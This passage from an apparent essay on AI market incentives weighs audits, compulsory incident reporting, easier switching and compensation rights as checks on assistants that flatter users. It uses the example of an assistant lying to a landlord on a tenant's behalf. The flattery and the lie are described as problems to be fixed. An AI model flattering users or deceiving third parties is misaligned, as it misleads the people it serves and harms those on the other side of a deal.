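An audit can raise the share of users who can tell a trustworthy product from a flattering one, because one auditor checks for all of them. The auditor can also examine what users have no reason to look at, such as whether an assistant lies to landlords. But auditing firms that developers choose and pay are also in a biological market, and developers may prefer a lenient auditor. Alalawi and colleagues' results suggest publishing auditors' records too, including which products they approved that later caused harm.

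Published incident records matter most for rare failures. Suppose a product gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A user who has 500 conversations a year has about a 5 percent chance of receiving it that year, but among a million such users it happens about 50,000 times a year. A shared record would make the pattern obvious, but only if it counts incidents per conversation, since a popular product will have more incidents. Reporting also has to be compulsory, because if one developer reports 30 incidents and another hides all but 5, users who trust the figures will switch to the second developer's product.

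Easier switching would help users who already know that a product is bad but don't want to lose years of saved conversations and settings. In the example where only 21 percent of users respond, making everyone free to leave would raise the share to 30 percent, enough to make trustworthiness the better strategy. But if flattery also wins users, trustworthiness needs half of users to respond, and easier switching would mainly help flattering products. Regulators would do better to introduce audits and incident records before making switching easier, or at the same time.

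Developers can also change which choices they learn from, for example by asking users to rate advice a month later instead of immediately. Cheng and colleagues suggest warning users about flattery, in the hope that they will like it less when they recognize it.

None of this gives the tenant a reason to choose the honest assistant. Audits might even help ruthless customers find the most ruthless product. The people on the other side of the deal need some power, such as the right to refuse to deal with an assistant that has a record of lying, or to claim compensation. If the landlord could recover the 3 points from the tenant or the developer, the lie would no longer be worth telling, provided that someone discovered it more than a third of the time.
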